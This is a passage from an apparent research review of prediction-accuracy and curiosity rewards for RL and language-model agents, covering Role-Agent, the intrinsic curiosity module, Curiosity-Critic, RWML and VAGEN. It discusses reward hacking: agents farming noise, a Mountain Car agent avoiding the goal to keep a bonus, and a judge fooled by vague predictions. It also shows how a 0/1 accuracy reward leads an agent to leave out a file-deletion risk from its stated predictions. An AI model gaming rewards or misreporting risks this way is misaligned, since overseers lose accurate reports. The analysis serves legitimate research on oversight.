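An agent may find a plate by searching sensibly or by happening to open the right cabinet, and it earns the same task reward either way. *Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the agent's predictions to distinguish these cases. If an agent that understands its actions can predict their results, a success with poor predictions probably owes more to chance and should earn less credit. *Role-Agent* therefore multiplies the task reward by a factor that rises with prediction accuracy.

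Luck can make a large difference to rewards. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) studied agents whose tools failed at random, at a fault rate of 0.25. The experiment combined eight schedules of failures with eight samples of the agent's behaviour on each of 16 tasks. Luck accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in reward at the start of training, and 44% to 53% after 100 training steps.

But a correct prediction can also be lucky. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that forecasts of real events can come true by guesswork or fail despite good support. In the workshop, an agent with a perfect model gives each of the four observations a probability of 0.25, so its log loss is always 1.386 nats. An overconfident agent might give one observation a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its loss is only 0.03 on the quarter of visits when the favored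 observation occurs, but its average loss is 3.46. The perfect model therefore has a lower loss over many visits, but a single visit is weak evidence of skill.

Skilful actions can also have unpredictable results. Gao and colleagues found that newly revealed objects are hard to predict, but an agent looking for a plate should still open the cabinets most likely to contain it. A rule that treats poor predictions as a sign of luck would therefore give a sensible search too little credit. It might also encourage agents to choose actions whose results are easy to predict.

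Researchers could directly test whether prediction scores distinguish lucky successes by controlling when tools fail. They would compare successes that happened only under a favourable schedule of tool failures with successes that happened under almost any schedule. Prediction scores would have to be clearly lower for the lucky successes. Role-Agent's overall gains aren't enough evidence of this, because the system also changes which tasks the agent practises.

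*Luck Is Not Skill* removes some of the luck without using predictions. It gives every rollout in a group the same schedule of tool failures, so that no rollout scores higher just because its tools worked. But GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all get the same reward, and this happened in 52% to 54% of these groups, compared with about 13% of ordinary groups.

### Do competent agents learn to predict anyway?

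Rewarding accurate predictions may be unnecessary if agents learn to predict while learning their tasks. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) tested this in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* by withholding most observations from their agents. At each step, the policy received the real observation with a fixed probability. Otherwise, it received a substitute that an internal model computed from the previous observation and action. Training adjusted the policy and the internal model only to increase the task reward, and never compared the model's output with the real observation.

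In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. Agents could still do this when they saw one frame in ten, and succeeded about half the time when they saw one in twenty. Some of the internal models had become rough simulators. Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside them, and the best of these policies could swing up the pole in the actual task, although they balanced it only briefly.

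The internal models learned only what the task required. In one model, the pole came to rest at a slant. In a grid world where agents collected apples and avoided fires, a typical model made reliable predictions only for moves down and to the right. When agents in the pole task could see most of the frames, they didn't learn a useful model.

This result weakens the claim that agents need an explicit prediction objective to learn a world model. It provides less evidence about sparse rewards, because the reward in the pole task depended on the positions of the cart and pole throughout the episode. Hiding observations also created a need for prediction that many agents don't have. A language agent, for example, normally receives every reply from its environment, so it has no missing observations to predict.

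Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more general result. They consider an agent that can see the whole state of an environment with finitely many states. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem shows that the agent's choices are enough to estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

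√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent must choose between incompatible goals. Suppose one goal is for a lamp to come on at most k times in a series of presses, and the other is for it to come on more than k times. A competent agent will pursue the goal that is more likely to succeed, so the value of k at which its choice changes shows roughly how often the lamp comes on. If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate for a lamp that comes on half the time will be within 0.075 of the true probability.

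Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state.

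The theorem implies that an agent that is good at many long tasks must already have learned a great deal about what its actions do. But it assumes a competent agent and doesn't show how to train one. An agent that almost never succeeds may learn too little from a sparse task reward to become competent, so there is still an argument for extra feedback. *Qwen-AgentWorld* even cites the theorem as a reason to train world modelling explicitly.

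Agents with narrower abilities may not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. In the three-option example, which has only one step, an agent can choose the workshop every time without knowing what the random screen might show. An accuracy reward would still encourage it to learn the sixteen images.

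### Stating a prediction before acting

Accuracy rewards might also help people supervise agents. If an agent states what it expects before it acts, an overseer can block an action whose predicted result is unacceptable, or later compare the prediction with what happened. A mismatch suggests that the agent misunderstood its action or misreported it. *world models* (2025), a post on a personal blog, proposes something like this for web agents. Before clicking a link or submitting a form, the agent would describe the expected consequence and label the action safe, unsafe or uncertain.

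This only works if the stated prediction matches the expectation that guides the agent's choice. An accuracy reward gives the agent a reason to use what it knows, but the best-scoring prediction may still leave out what the overseer needs. Suppose a command has a 10% chance of deleting a user's files, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the outcome that occurs and 0 otherwise. Predicting that the files will survive earns 0.9 on average and predicting their deletion earns 0.1, so the agent does best by never mentioning the risk. RWML's reward is similar, usually 1 if the prediction is close enough to the real observation and 0 if it isn't.

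Scoring stated probabilities with log loss would remove this incentive. If the true risk were 10%, the agent's expected loss would be 0.325 nats for reporting 10% and 0.470 for reporting 1%. But the forecast would cover only what the agent will observe, as with the SmartVault's camera.

An agent's actions may also have little to do with its predictions. In an example from Che and colleagues, an agent trained on wrong observations was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It reasoned that the microwave wouldn't heat the apple because the apple wasn't inside, but it gave the command to heat the apple anyway, and the command worked.

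At 710 decision points, a model trained on correct observations favoured the real next observation over a wrong one by 9.19 nats more than a model trained on wrong observations did, a factor of almost 10,000 in the odds. After reasoning, the two models still chose similar actions, so in these models, at least, predictions were a poor guide to what the agent would do.

A stronger test would be to change what the agent expects and check whether its prediction and action change together. For example, researchers could tell the agent that the microwave is broken. If it predicts that using the microwave will fail but still tries to use it when a working stove is available, the prediction probably isn't guiding the action.

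Some methods check the action directly. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses tasks in which a simulator can verify exactly what the agent should believe. Its main reward compares the agent's action with the choice of a teacher that acts on this exact belief. A variant also scores the agent's written belief. Rewarding both should make it harder for the agent to state one belief and act on another, but few real tasks have an exact belief to check against.

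An overseer could also avoid relying on the agent's statements. *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight* proposes examining the agent's weights and activations for signs of a harmful goal, which the overseer has to detect before the agent achieves it. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a world model from the agent's choices. The model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, but it could still miss rare events. With n at 101 and δ at 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.01 could be as large as 0.015, so the model might put that probability at zero.

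## What happens when an agent is rewarded for being surprised?

A curiosity reward, the opposite of an accuracy reward, pays an agent for outcomes it predicts badly. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two versions in 1991. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, put both into one notation, in which e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ) is the error of a world model with parameters θₜ on the step the agent has just taken. One version pays the agent the error itself:

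rₜ = e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ)

The world model then trains on what happened, which changes its parameters to θₜ₊₁. The other version pays for the resulting improvement:

rₜ = e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ) − e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ₊₁)

Both versions use prediction error to collect data. The agent goes where its predictions fail, and the world model trains on what it finds there. As the model learns, the error and the curiosity reward should both shrink, and the agent moves on. If the error stays high for reasons that learning can't fix, the reward stays high too, and the agent may not move on.

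### The intrinsic curiosity module

Images often contain details that no model can predict. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would keep watching the leaves, because no model can predict the position of every leaf, even though the leaves have no effect on the agent. Pathak and colleagues wanted the prediction error to cover only things that the agent controls or that can affect it, such as another vehicle.

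Their intrinsic curiosity module therefore predicts features of the image instead of pixels. An encoder turns each image s into a list of features φ(s). An inverse model uses the features from before and after a step, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), to predict which action the agent took. The encoder and the inverse model are trained together to improve this prediction. The features therefore keep information that helps identify the action, but training does not reward keeping information about the leaves.

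A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action:

φ̂(sₜ₊₁) = f(φ(sₜ), aₜ)

The curiosity reward is the squared error of this prediction, with a scaling factor η:

rₜ = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The module needs both the forward and inverse models. If the encoder were trained only to make the forward model accurate, it could give every image the same features, and the prediction would always be perfect. The inverse model prevents this because it couldn't guess the action from identical features.

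Pathak and colleagues tested the curiosity module in VizDoom, a 3D game in which the agent had to find a vest somewhere in nine rooms and got a reward of 1 only for finding it. When the agent started 270 steps away, the standard algorithm A3C never found the vest on its own but always found it with the module. From 350 steps away, A3C alone still failed every time, while A3C with the module succeeded in two out of three runs (66%).

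A version that predicted pixels also solved the 270-step task, but it did much worse when white noise covered 40% of the image. The feature-based agent still got a perfect score with the noise. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, none of those agents found the vest. The content of the signal mattered here, unlike in the coin-flip comparison by Che and colleagues.

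The module also worked without any task reward. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity alone got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying cut it off from new parts of the game. It got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent never saw past the pit, so it had no signal that anything was there.

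### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) took this much further by training agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. They also hid the signal that an episode had ended. In some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive, so leaving the signal in would have made curiosity look better than it was. Without the signal, dying only returns the agent to the start of the game, which earns little reward because the agent can already predict it.

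The study compared four ways of representing the screen: raw pixels, features from an inverse model, features from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images), and features from a network with fixed random weights. Pixels did badly everywhere. Inverse-model features earned more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and random features did so in 70%. Burda and colleagues think random features work well partly because they never change, which gives the forward model a stable target. Inverse-model features carried over to new Mario levels better than random features did, but this was tested on only two pairs of levels.

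An agent rewarded only for surprise can still earn points in video games. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and each hit scores. As more bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the curious agent keeps hitting them. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and progress often go together. The results may therefore depend as much on how games are designed as on curiosity. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play.

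Curiosity also helped when combined with a task reward. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end, agents trained with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents trained with both rewards usually learned to reach it every time.

### The noisy-TV problem

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-model and random features, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

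The inverse model handled white noise in VizDoom because the noise was unrelated to the agent's actions. But when the agent has a remote control for a television, a change of picture is good evidence that it pressed the button. The features therefore have to encode the picture, and the forward model cannot predict which picture comes next.

Even a perfect world model does not help. As Burda and colleagues point out, the expected reward for a random transition is then its entropy, and the agent seeks out the transitions with the most entropy. In the three-option example, suppose the world model has learned everything it can and the agent receives the task reward plus β times the log loss. The three places are then worth:

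- A (blank room): 0
- B (workshop): 0.2 + 1.386β
- C (random screen): 2.773β

The screen is worth more than the workshop when 2.773β > 0.2 + 1.386β, or when β is above about 0.144. At β = 0.1, the workshop is worth 0.339 and the screen 0.277. At β = 0.2, the workshop is worth 0.477 and the screen 0.555.

Choosing a small β is only a partial solution. Designers want curiosity to help when an agent has not yet found any task reward in the workshop, but at that stage the agent values the workshop at only 1.386β, so it prefers the screen at every positive β.

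The bonus also favours the screen more strongly as the model improves. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over all 21 possible observations has the same loss everywhere, ln 21 or 3.045 nats, so the bonus is the same everywhere too. The bias towards the screen appears only once the model has learned to predict the blank room and the workshop.

An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck on randomness that is already part of its environment, even if nobody adds a television. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in the Atari game Bank Heist, where a getaway car drives through mazes and robs banks. Each time the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks move to random places. The player can also drop dynamite, and the agent could not predict when it would explode. An agent with the curiosity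 module repeatedly drove in and out of the maze, dropping dynamite. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

Burda and colleagues add that prediction error can also stay high in an environment with no randomness, if the world model is too small, the learning algorithm is poor or some information is hidden.

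### Telling noise from what the agent can learn

Bhaskara and Wang built a small test for remedies. Their agent moves around a 30 by 30 grid where each cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell's picture stays the same in the left half of the grid, but changes randomly on every visit in the right half. The world model predicts the picture from the cell's position, and the score is its average error on the left half after 35,000 steps. An agent that spends its time in the right half collects little useful data and ends with a high error.

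| What the agent earns a reward for | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar pictures (random network distillation) | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step fall in prediction error | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar positions (random network distillation) | 2.22 |
| Error above the estimated noise (Curiosity-Critic) | 1.86 |
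| Error above the true noise | 1.74 |

These are averages over five runs. Random movement does well here because the agent starts beside the learnable half and no walls block its path. It would be much less competitive in a maze. Still, four of the curiosity rewards did worse than no reward, and the agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the left half.

Schmidhuber's second version, which rewards learning progress, should ignore noise because the model cannot get better at predicting it. Once the model in the three-option example has learned all it can, progress is zero in all three places, so the agent chooses the workshop for its task reward.

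Progress is hard to measure from one observation. Suppose the model correctly gives each of the screen's sixteen images a probability of 1/16, sees one of them, and raises that image's probability to 0.08. Its loss on that image falls from 2.773 to 2.526 nats, so the agent receives a reward of 0.247 for progress. But the model has become slightly worse, since the next image is no more likely to be that one than any other. The one-step version can therefore reward the agent for any noise that the model briefly fits. Measuring progress on fresh observations would avoid this but require many more samples. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, so they chose better features instead.

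In random network distillation, a method from 2018, a network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list. The reward is the second network's error, which is small for observations like those the agent has often seen and large for unfamiliar ones. The method doesn't predict outcomes, and the target list depends only on the current observation, so a random jump between two familiar scenes produces little reward.

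With only sixteen images on the screen, the second network would eventually learn them all and the reward would disappear. But 200 random pixels can form 2²⁰⁰ pictures, so the agent will never see the same one twice, which explains the gap between the two versions in the table. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same weakness in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when they added an action that replaced the next game frame with a small photograph. Both random network distillation and the curiosity module lost their advantage. The method can therefore handle randomness among familiar observations, but it fails when noise keeps producing new ones.

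An agent can train several world models and receive a reward equal to the variance of their predictions, which leads it to explore places where the models disagree. Planners can use the same disagreement to decide which places to avoid. At a source of noise, every model gradually learns to predict the same average outcome, so the reward fades even though all of the models are still wrong on each visit. In a simple simulation by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, disagreement fell both where the signal followed a smooth curve and where it was pure noise.

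Disagreement falls more slowly for noisier sources, however. If each model learns the average of n separate samples with variance σ², the variance between their estimates is about σ²/n, so a source with four times the variance needs four times as many visits before the reward drops to the same level. Disagreement may also persist when the noise is part of the input, because the models have no shared data about a picture that none of them has seen. Training several models also takes more compute. Bhaskara and Wang left the method out of their comparison because they tested only rewards that a single world model can supply.

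**Estimating the noise.** Mavor-Parker and colleagues have one network predict both the next observation and the variance of its own error. For a single number s, with prediction ŝ and predicted variance σ̂², the basic training loss is

½ · (s − ŝ)²/σ̂² + ½ · log σ̂²

A larger σ̂² reduces the first term and increases the second, so the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. The agent's reward is the actual squared error minus the predicted one:

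r = (s − ŝ)² − ησ̂²

With η = 1, the agent soon gets no reward from the lamp that comes on half the time, because the network learns to predict the constant squared error of 0.25.

In small grid worlds with four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. An ordinary curious agent visited far fewer states as a result, while the agent that subtracted noise was almost unaffected. In Bank Heist, adding the noise estimate to the curiosity module made the car cover more of the maze but score fewer points.

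This approach is weakest in unfamiliar situations. The model can account for any error by predicting a higher variance, even when it could still learn to remove that error, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that these variance estimates are unreliable for data unlike the training data. The agent may therefore mistake a new source of noise for something worth exploring, or dismiss a new place as noise when it is only difficult to predict.

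### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang's own method also subtracts an estimate of the noise, but they reach it from a different goal. They want to pay the agent for every later fall in error across all the steps it has ever taken. Calculating that directly would mean running the model over its whole history after each update. For any one step, though, the falls form a chain in which the middle terms cancel:

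(eₜ − eₜ₊₁) + (eₜ₊₁ − eₜ₊₂) + … = eₜ − e_end

The total is the error at the time of the visit minus the error that remains at the end of training. The remaining error is unknown at the time of the visit, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The reward is

rₜ = e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ) − c(sₜ, aₜ)

where c is the critic's estimate. After each update of the world model, the critic trains to predict the error that is left. This is an easier job than predicting the picture itself, since the critic only has to learn how hard a cell is. Schmidhuber's two rewards are special cases: the error reward sets c to zero, and the progress reward sets it to the error after a single update.

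In the grid world, the critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. The world model's error on learnable cells fell below 3.0 at step 13,400, compared with step 21,700 for random network distillation on positions. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 95.3% when the true noise level replaced the critic's estimate.

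An agent's final error must depend on the order of its visits, or how evenly they covered the cells, as well as on how much time it spent in the learnable half. The agent rewarded for reaching rarely visited cells spent 58.7% of its late steps in that half and finished with an error of 5.59. A version of Curiosity-Critic that used a lookup table instead of a network spent only 32.0% there but finished at 1.91.

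The test also makes the critic's task easier, because a cell's position determines exactly how noisy it is. The method would work poorly if the noise level depended on something missing from the critic's input. Early in training, it can also misclassify a hard but learnable place as noisy, because both kinds of place still have high error after one update. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested it on Atari games or other large environments.

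### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

All these methods are meant to measure surprise better, whereas *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) changes how the agent is rewarded. Its version of potential-based reward shaping gives a bonus only for changes in a running measure of what the agent has gained so far. If that measure never falls and has an upper limit, the total remaining bonus eventually becomes negligible. The paper proves that, late enough in training, a policy that is optimal for the task reward and bonus combined is also nearly optimal for the task.

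For curiosity, the measure could be the world model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions, which an agent cannot keep raising forever by watching television. Lidayan and colleagues tested the principle in Mountain Car, where a car must first climb the slope behind it to gain enough speed to reach a flag. When they gave the agent a bonus for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. When they gave the bonus only for increases in the greatest distance so far, the agent reached the flag sooner than it did with no bonus.

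The theorem guarantees where training ends up, not how long it takes. A measure that counted distinct pictures would have an upper limit, as the theorem requires, but with 200 random pixels that limit is 2²⁰⁰, so the agent could watch the screen for any practical length of time and still receive reward.

### After the error has fallen

A curiosity reward shrinks as the agent learns to predict the outcomes of its actions, and this can damage the policy. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moved it to the third. It covered an average distance of 319 without further training, but only 97 after further training on curiosity alone. The agent kept reaching a point it could not pass and had already learned everything before that point, so its reward was close to zero and the policy gradually got worse.

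It makes sense to treat curiosity as preparation for learning a task. In VizDoom, one agent first explored a different map using only a curiosity reward, then trained with the task reward added. It learned faster than an agent that trained with both rewards from scratch.

Because the reward fades in places a curious agent has learned, the agent keeps leaving them, and its average error on the steps it takes may stay high while its world model gets better. Engineers can see the improvement by measuring the model's error on a fixed test set, such as the 450 learnable cells in Bhaskara and Wang's grid.

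### Curiosity rewards for language models

Several recent methods apply curiosity to language models, but many of them measure something other than prediction error about action outcomes. When a model reasons to an answer without using tools, it has no environment to be surprised by. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the next state is just the text so far plus the token the model has just chosen. A world model of that process would therefore never make a prediction error.

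The bonus in these methods usually depends on how unusual the model's own text is:

- *CDE* (2025) pays for responses that the model itself finds improbable.
- *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) does the same for individual reasoning steps, with a penalty that stops a few very unlikely tokens from dominating.
- *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often the model has produced similar reasoning and pays more for rare kinds. It reports significant gains over strong baselines on reasoning benchmarks.
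- One method listed in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) applies random network distillation to whole attempts at a problem.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, object to describing a bonus for varied output as curiosity. They accept that varied output can be useful, but the model learns nothing from such a bonus about how the world responds to its actions. The model also becomes its own noisy television, because it can always earn more of the bonus by producing stranger text. *CDE* recognises this danger and limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward.

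*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) gives its bonus only to wrong answers. It adds the bonus after calculating the advantages because, in GRPO, a small bonus added earlier could count as much as a correct answer when every answer in the group is wrong.

*What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a three-billion-parameter vision-language model with a reward for surprise. The tasks are two grid puzzles, indoor navigation, controlling a robot arm and reproducing images in code. Before each action, the agent describes in words what it expects to see. A small network called a projector converts the model's internal state at the end of this description into image features. The agent then receives the squared difference between these features and those of the real next image, multiplied by 0.1 or 0.3, on top of its other rewards.

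Li and colleagues added this reward to three existing training methods. VAGEN trains agents to reason about the present and future state of the world, and its full version includes a reward from a language model that judges the reasoning. The scores below are averages over the five tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Without curiosity | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| VAGEN, full rewards | 0.81 | 0.86 |
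| VAGEN, sparser rewards | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Turn-level PPO | 0.55 | 0.69 |

More than half of the largest gain came from the robot arm, where average success rose from 0.25 to 0.66. The agent without curiosity never placed or stacked an object. With curiosity, it always placed the object and stacked it 63% of the time. One would expect this pattern if curiosity mainly helps an agent find rewards it otherwise never reaches.

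Curiosity was a weak substitute for the judge's reward. On the puzzle Sokoban, removing the judge's reward from VAGEN lowered success from 0.79 to 0.63, and adding curiosity raised it only to 0.67. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the curiosity reward, because prediction error also trains the agent's image encoder. The reward seems to contribute, since results were best when it had a moderate weight and worse when the weight was very small or as high as 0.5.

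The curiosity reward in this system tended to vanish too early because the projector learned to match the image features long before the agent had mastered the tasks. Li and colleagues therefore reset the projector whenever its error stopped changing. The error jumped after each reset, and the success rate then rose. The resets seem to help, but they weaken the link between surprise and learning. Right after a reset, the agent gets a reward in familiar places because the reset erased what the projector had learned about them.

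*WorldLLM* (2025) follows Schmidhuber's loop more closely. A language model writes hypotheses about how an environment works, and a separate agent is rewarded for finding outcomes that the current hypotheses make unlikely. The language model then revises its hypotheses to fit the new evidence, without changing its weights. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, plain prediction error worked best as the reward, and a reward based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

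AutoDiscovery bases its reward on changes in belief instead of prediction error. It measures a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and gives the search more reward the more that belief changes. An experiment with a random result can produce prediction error every time, but it earns little reward once the model predicts that the result will be random.

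Amayuelas and colleagues propose tests of whether a language agent is curious in this sense. After the agent explores, its prediction error on new cases should fall more than that of a control agent that did not see the same observations. Given two actions of similar value for the task, the agent should prefer the more informative one, and that preference should disappear when the curiosity reward is switched off.

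## How have language-model agents been rewarded for accurate predictions?

Three recent methods train language-model agents with rewards that depend on prediction accuracy, and they differ in whether an agent can increase its reward by acting differently. RWML (*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*) rewards predictions about actions the agent took earlier. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards predictions the agent makes while it acts. Role-Agent (Wang and colleagues, a separate group) uses prediction accuracy to scale the task reward.

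| | RWML | VAGEN | Role-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent predicts | The next observation | Key facts about the next state | The next few observations |
| What scores the prediction | Embeddings, or text overlap for tool replies | A language-model judge | Text overlap |
| Which tokens receive the reward | Reasoning and prediction | The whole response, including the action | The action |
| Can a different action raise the score? | No | Yes | Yes, if the rollout succeeds |

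RWML and Role-Agent use text environments. ALFWorld, the household simulation described earlier, can have more than 50 places to search, and some chores take an expert more than 50 steps. WebShop is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent searches and clicks to find an item that fits a written request. In τ²-Bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop, a phone company or an airline. It talks to a language model that plays the customer and uses software tools to solve the customer's problem.

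### RWML: predicting the results of recorded actions

In RWML's ALFWorld experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model first attempted 2,048 training tasks three times each, and the researchers split these attempts into single transitions. A transition contains the history so far, the action the model took and the observation that followed. During training, the model receives the history and the action, reasons in words about what will happen, and then predicts the next observation.

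RWML compares the predicted observation ô with the real observation o by the distance between their embeddings, E(ô) and E(o):

d = 1 − cos(E(ô), E(o))

The reward is 1 if d is below a threshold, set to 0.2 in ALFWorld, and 0 otherwise. The researchers warn that a threshold above 0.5 would encourage generic descriptions, while one below 0.1 would require almost exact wording. GRPO compares eight predictions of the same transition and applies each prediction's advantage to its reasoning and prediction tokens.

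The recorded action is part of the prompt, so RWML does not apply the advantage to it. If the transition is a visit to the random screen, all eight predictions are about that visit. The model cannot visit the blank room instead, so it can increase its reward only by predicting better. RWML can still change how the model acts, but only through parameters used for both prediction and action.

Some transitions are too easy to teach the model much. To find them, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on a tenth of the data and had it predict each remaining transition ten times. They classed about 30% of the transitions as easy and kept only one in ten of those. This filter keeps transitions that are hard to predict, including those that are hard only because they are random. With eight guesses at the random screen, there is a 40% chance that at least one is right, and GRPO gives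 that guess a large advantage. Over many visits, these lucky rewards favour no particular image, so they mostly add noise to the training.

The researchers compared RWML with supervised training that used the same transitions but taught the model to reproduce each observation word for word. They also trained models on the task reward, with or without prediction training first. The table shows average success rates over three runs. The model used for τ²-Bench had eight billion parameters.

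| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Supervised prediction | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Supervised prediction, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

In ALFWorld, RWML more than doubled the success rate without any task reward, although training on the task reward did far better. In τ²-Bench, the two training methods did about equally well. Under τ²-Bench's official settings, in which GPT-4.1 plays the customer and the agent has up to 100 steps, RWML alone reached 45.3% and the task reward alone reached 38.0%. Combining them raised the result only to 46.0%.

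Supervised prediction made the ALFWorld model nearly useless as an agent. The recorded transitions contain no reasoning, so the researchers left the reasoning blank in this version's training examples. They think training the model to copy exact wording also did harm. The model also lost general knowledge. Its MMLU-Redux score fell from 77.3 to 67.2, whereas RWML lowered it only to 74.9. But training on the task reward raised its ALFWorld success rate to 80.4%, almost the same as without supervised prediction.

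This failure doesn't show that a prediction loss is generally worse than a prediction reward. The supervised model trained only on prediction for a whole stage, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues add a prediction loss with a small weight while the agent learns its tasks.

### What RWML's controls show

RWML improved the model's predictions. On 512 new ALFWorld transitions, the share of predictions close enough to earn the reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. The researchers also hired two people to check 100 predictions from each model without knowing which model had written them. A prediction passed only if it contained everything critical to the task. The pass rate rose from 11% to 67%.

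The choice of score made a large difference to success on ALFWorld. When a language model judged the predictions instead, success was 14.5% with yes-or-no judgements and 3.6% with partial credit. The judge was easy to satisfy with vague predictions. For example, it gave full marks to a prediction that the next observation would "describe the contents of countertop 1", which is true of almost any visit to a countertop.

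Embeddings can also miss errors in τ²-Bench's tool replies, which are structured data, because a missing field may barely change the vector. RWML therefore uses ROUGE-L, a standard measure of text overlap, for these replies, which made up about 60% of the observations. The success rate was 38.8% with this approach and 34.7% with embeddings for all observations.

Removing the filter for easy transitions cut ALFWorld success to 2.9%, well below the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to data quality, because 43.2% of the untrained model's actions were invalid and their results could dominate the reward. When they repeated the test with scripted rollouts that contained no invalid actions, success on familiar tasks was 26.5% with the filter and 22.0% without it. An accuracy reward can therefore fail even when the agent cannot influence which transitions it must predict, if too many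 of them teach the wrong thing.

To test whether RWML's gains came from practice with the data or the response format, the researchers trained another model on the same transitions but rewarded it only for well-formed responses. It scored 15.1% in ALFWorld and 32.2% in τ²-Bench, barely higher than with no training. They conclude that RWML's gains came from learning to predict.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the coin-flip experiment by Che and colleagues, which used the same environment and a model of the same size. GRPO may explain the difference. Once every response in a group is well formed, all of them earn the same format reward and have zero advantage, so the format reward may have hardly changed the model. Coin-flip rewards still differ within a group, so they keep changing the model. The format-reward control shows that seeing the data is not enough, but not that the predictions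 have to be correct.

After RWML, the share of invalid or inefficient actions in ALFWorld fell from 59.3% to 39.5%, and the share of invalid tool calls in τ²-Bench fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. These drops must account for some of the higher success rates. They are weak evidence that the agents got better at predicting outcomes, though, because Che and colleagues found fewer failed commands even after training on wrong targets or coin flips.

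RWML's benefits also depend on the model and the environment. The seven-billion-parameter model from the ALFWorld tests gained little on τ²-Bench, while two stronger models improved substantially. On Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks, RWML raised success from 3.1% to 5.6% and cut the tool-call error rate from 41.8% to 31.6%. The researchers shortened long terminal replies to their first and last 50 tokens, so the model didn't have to predict the text in between.

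### VAGEN: predicting during live rollouts

VAGEN trains a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on the five tasks that Li and colleagues later used to test curiosity. On each turn, the agent writes one response in which it describes the current state, reasons about what to do, predicts the next state and then gives its action.

Wang and colleagues first scored the agent's descriptions with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, but CLIP missed fine spatial details. They then switched to a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, which compares the descriptions with facts from the simulator. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, GPT-4.1 nano checks the directions between the player, box and target. In the robot-arm task, coordinates count as correct if they are within ten units.

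The reward for a turn is

rₜ = 0.5 · m(ŝₜ, sₜ) + 0.5 · m(ŝₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) + format reward + task reward

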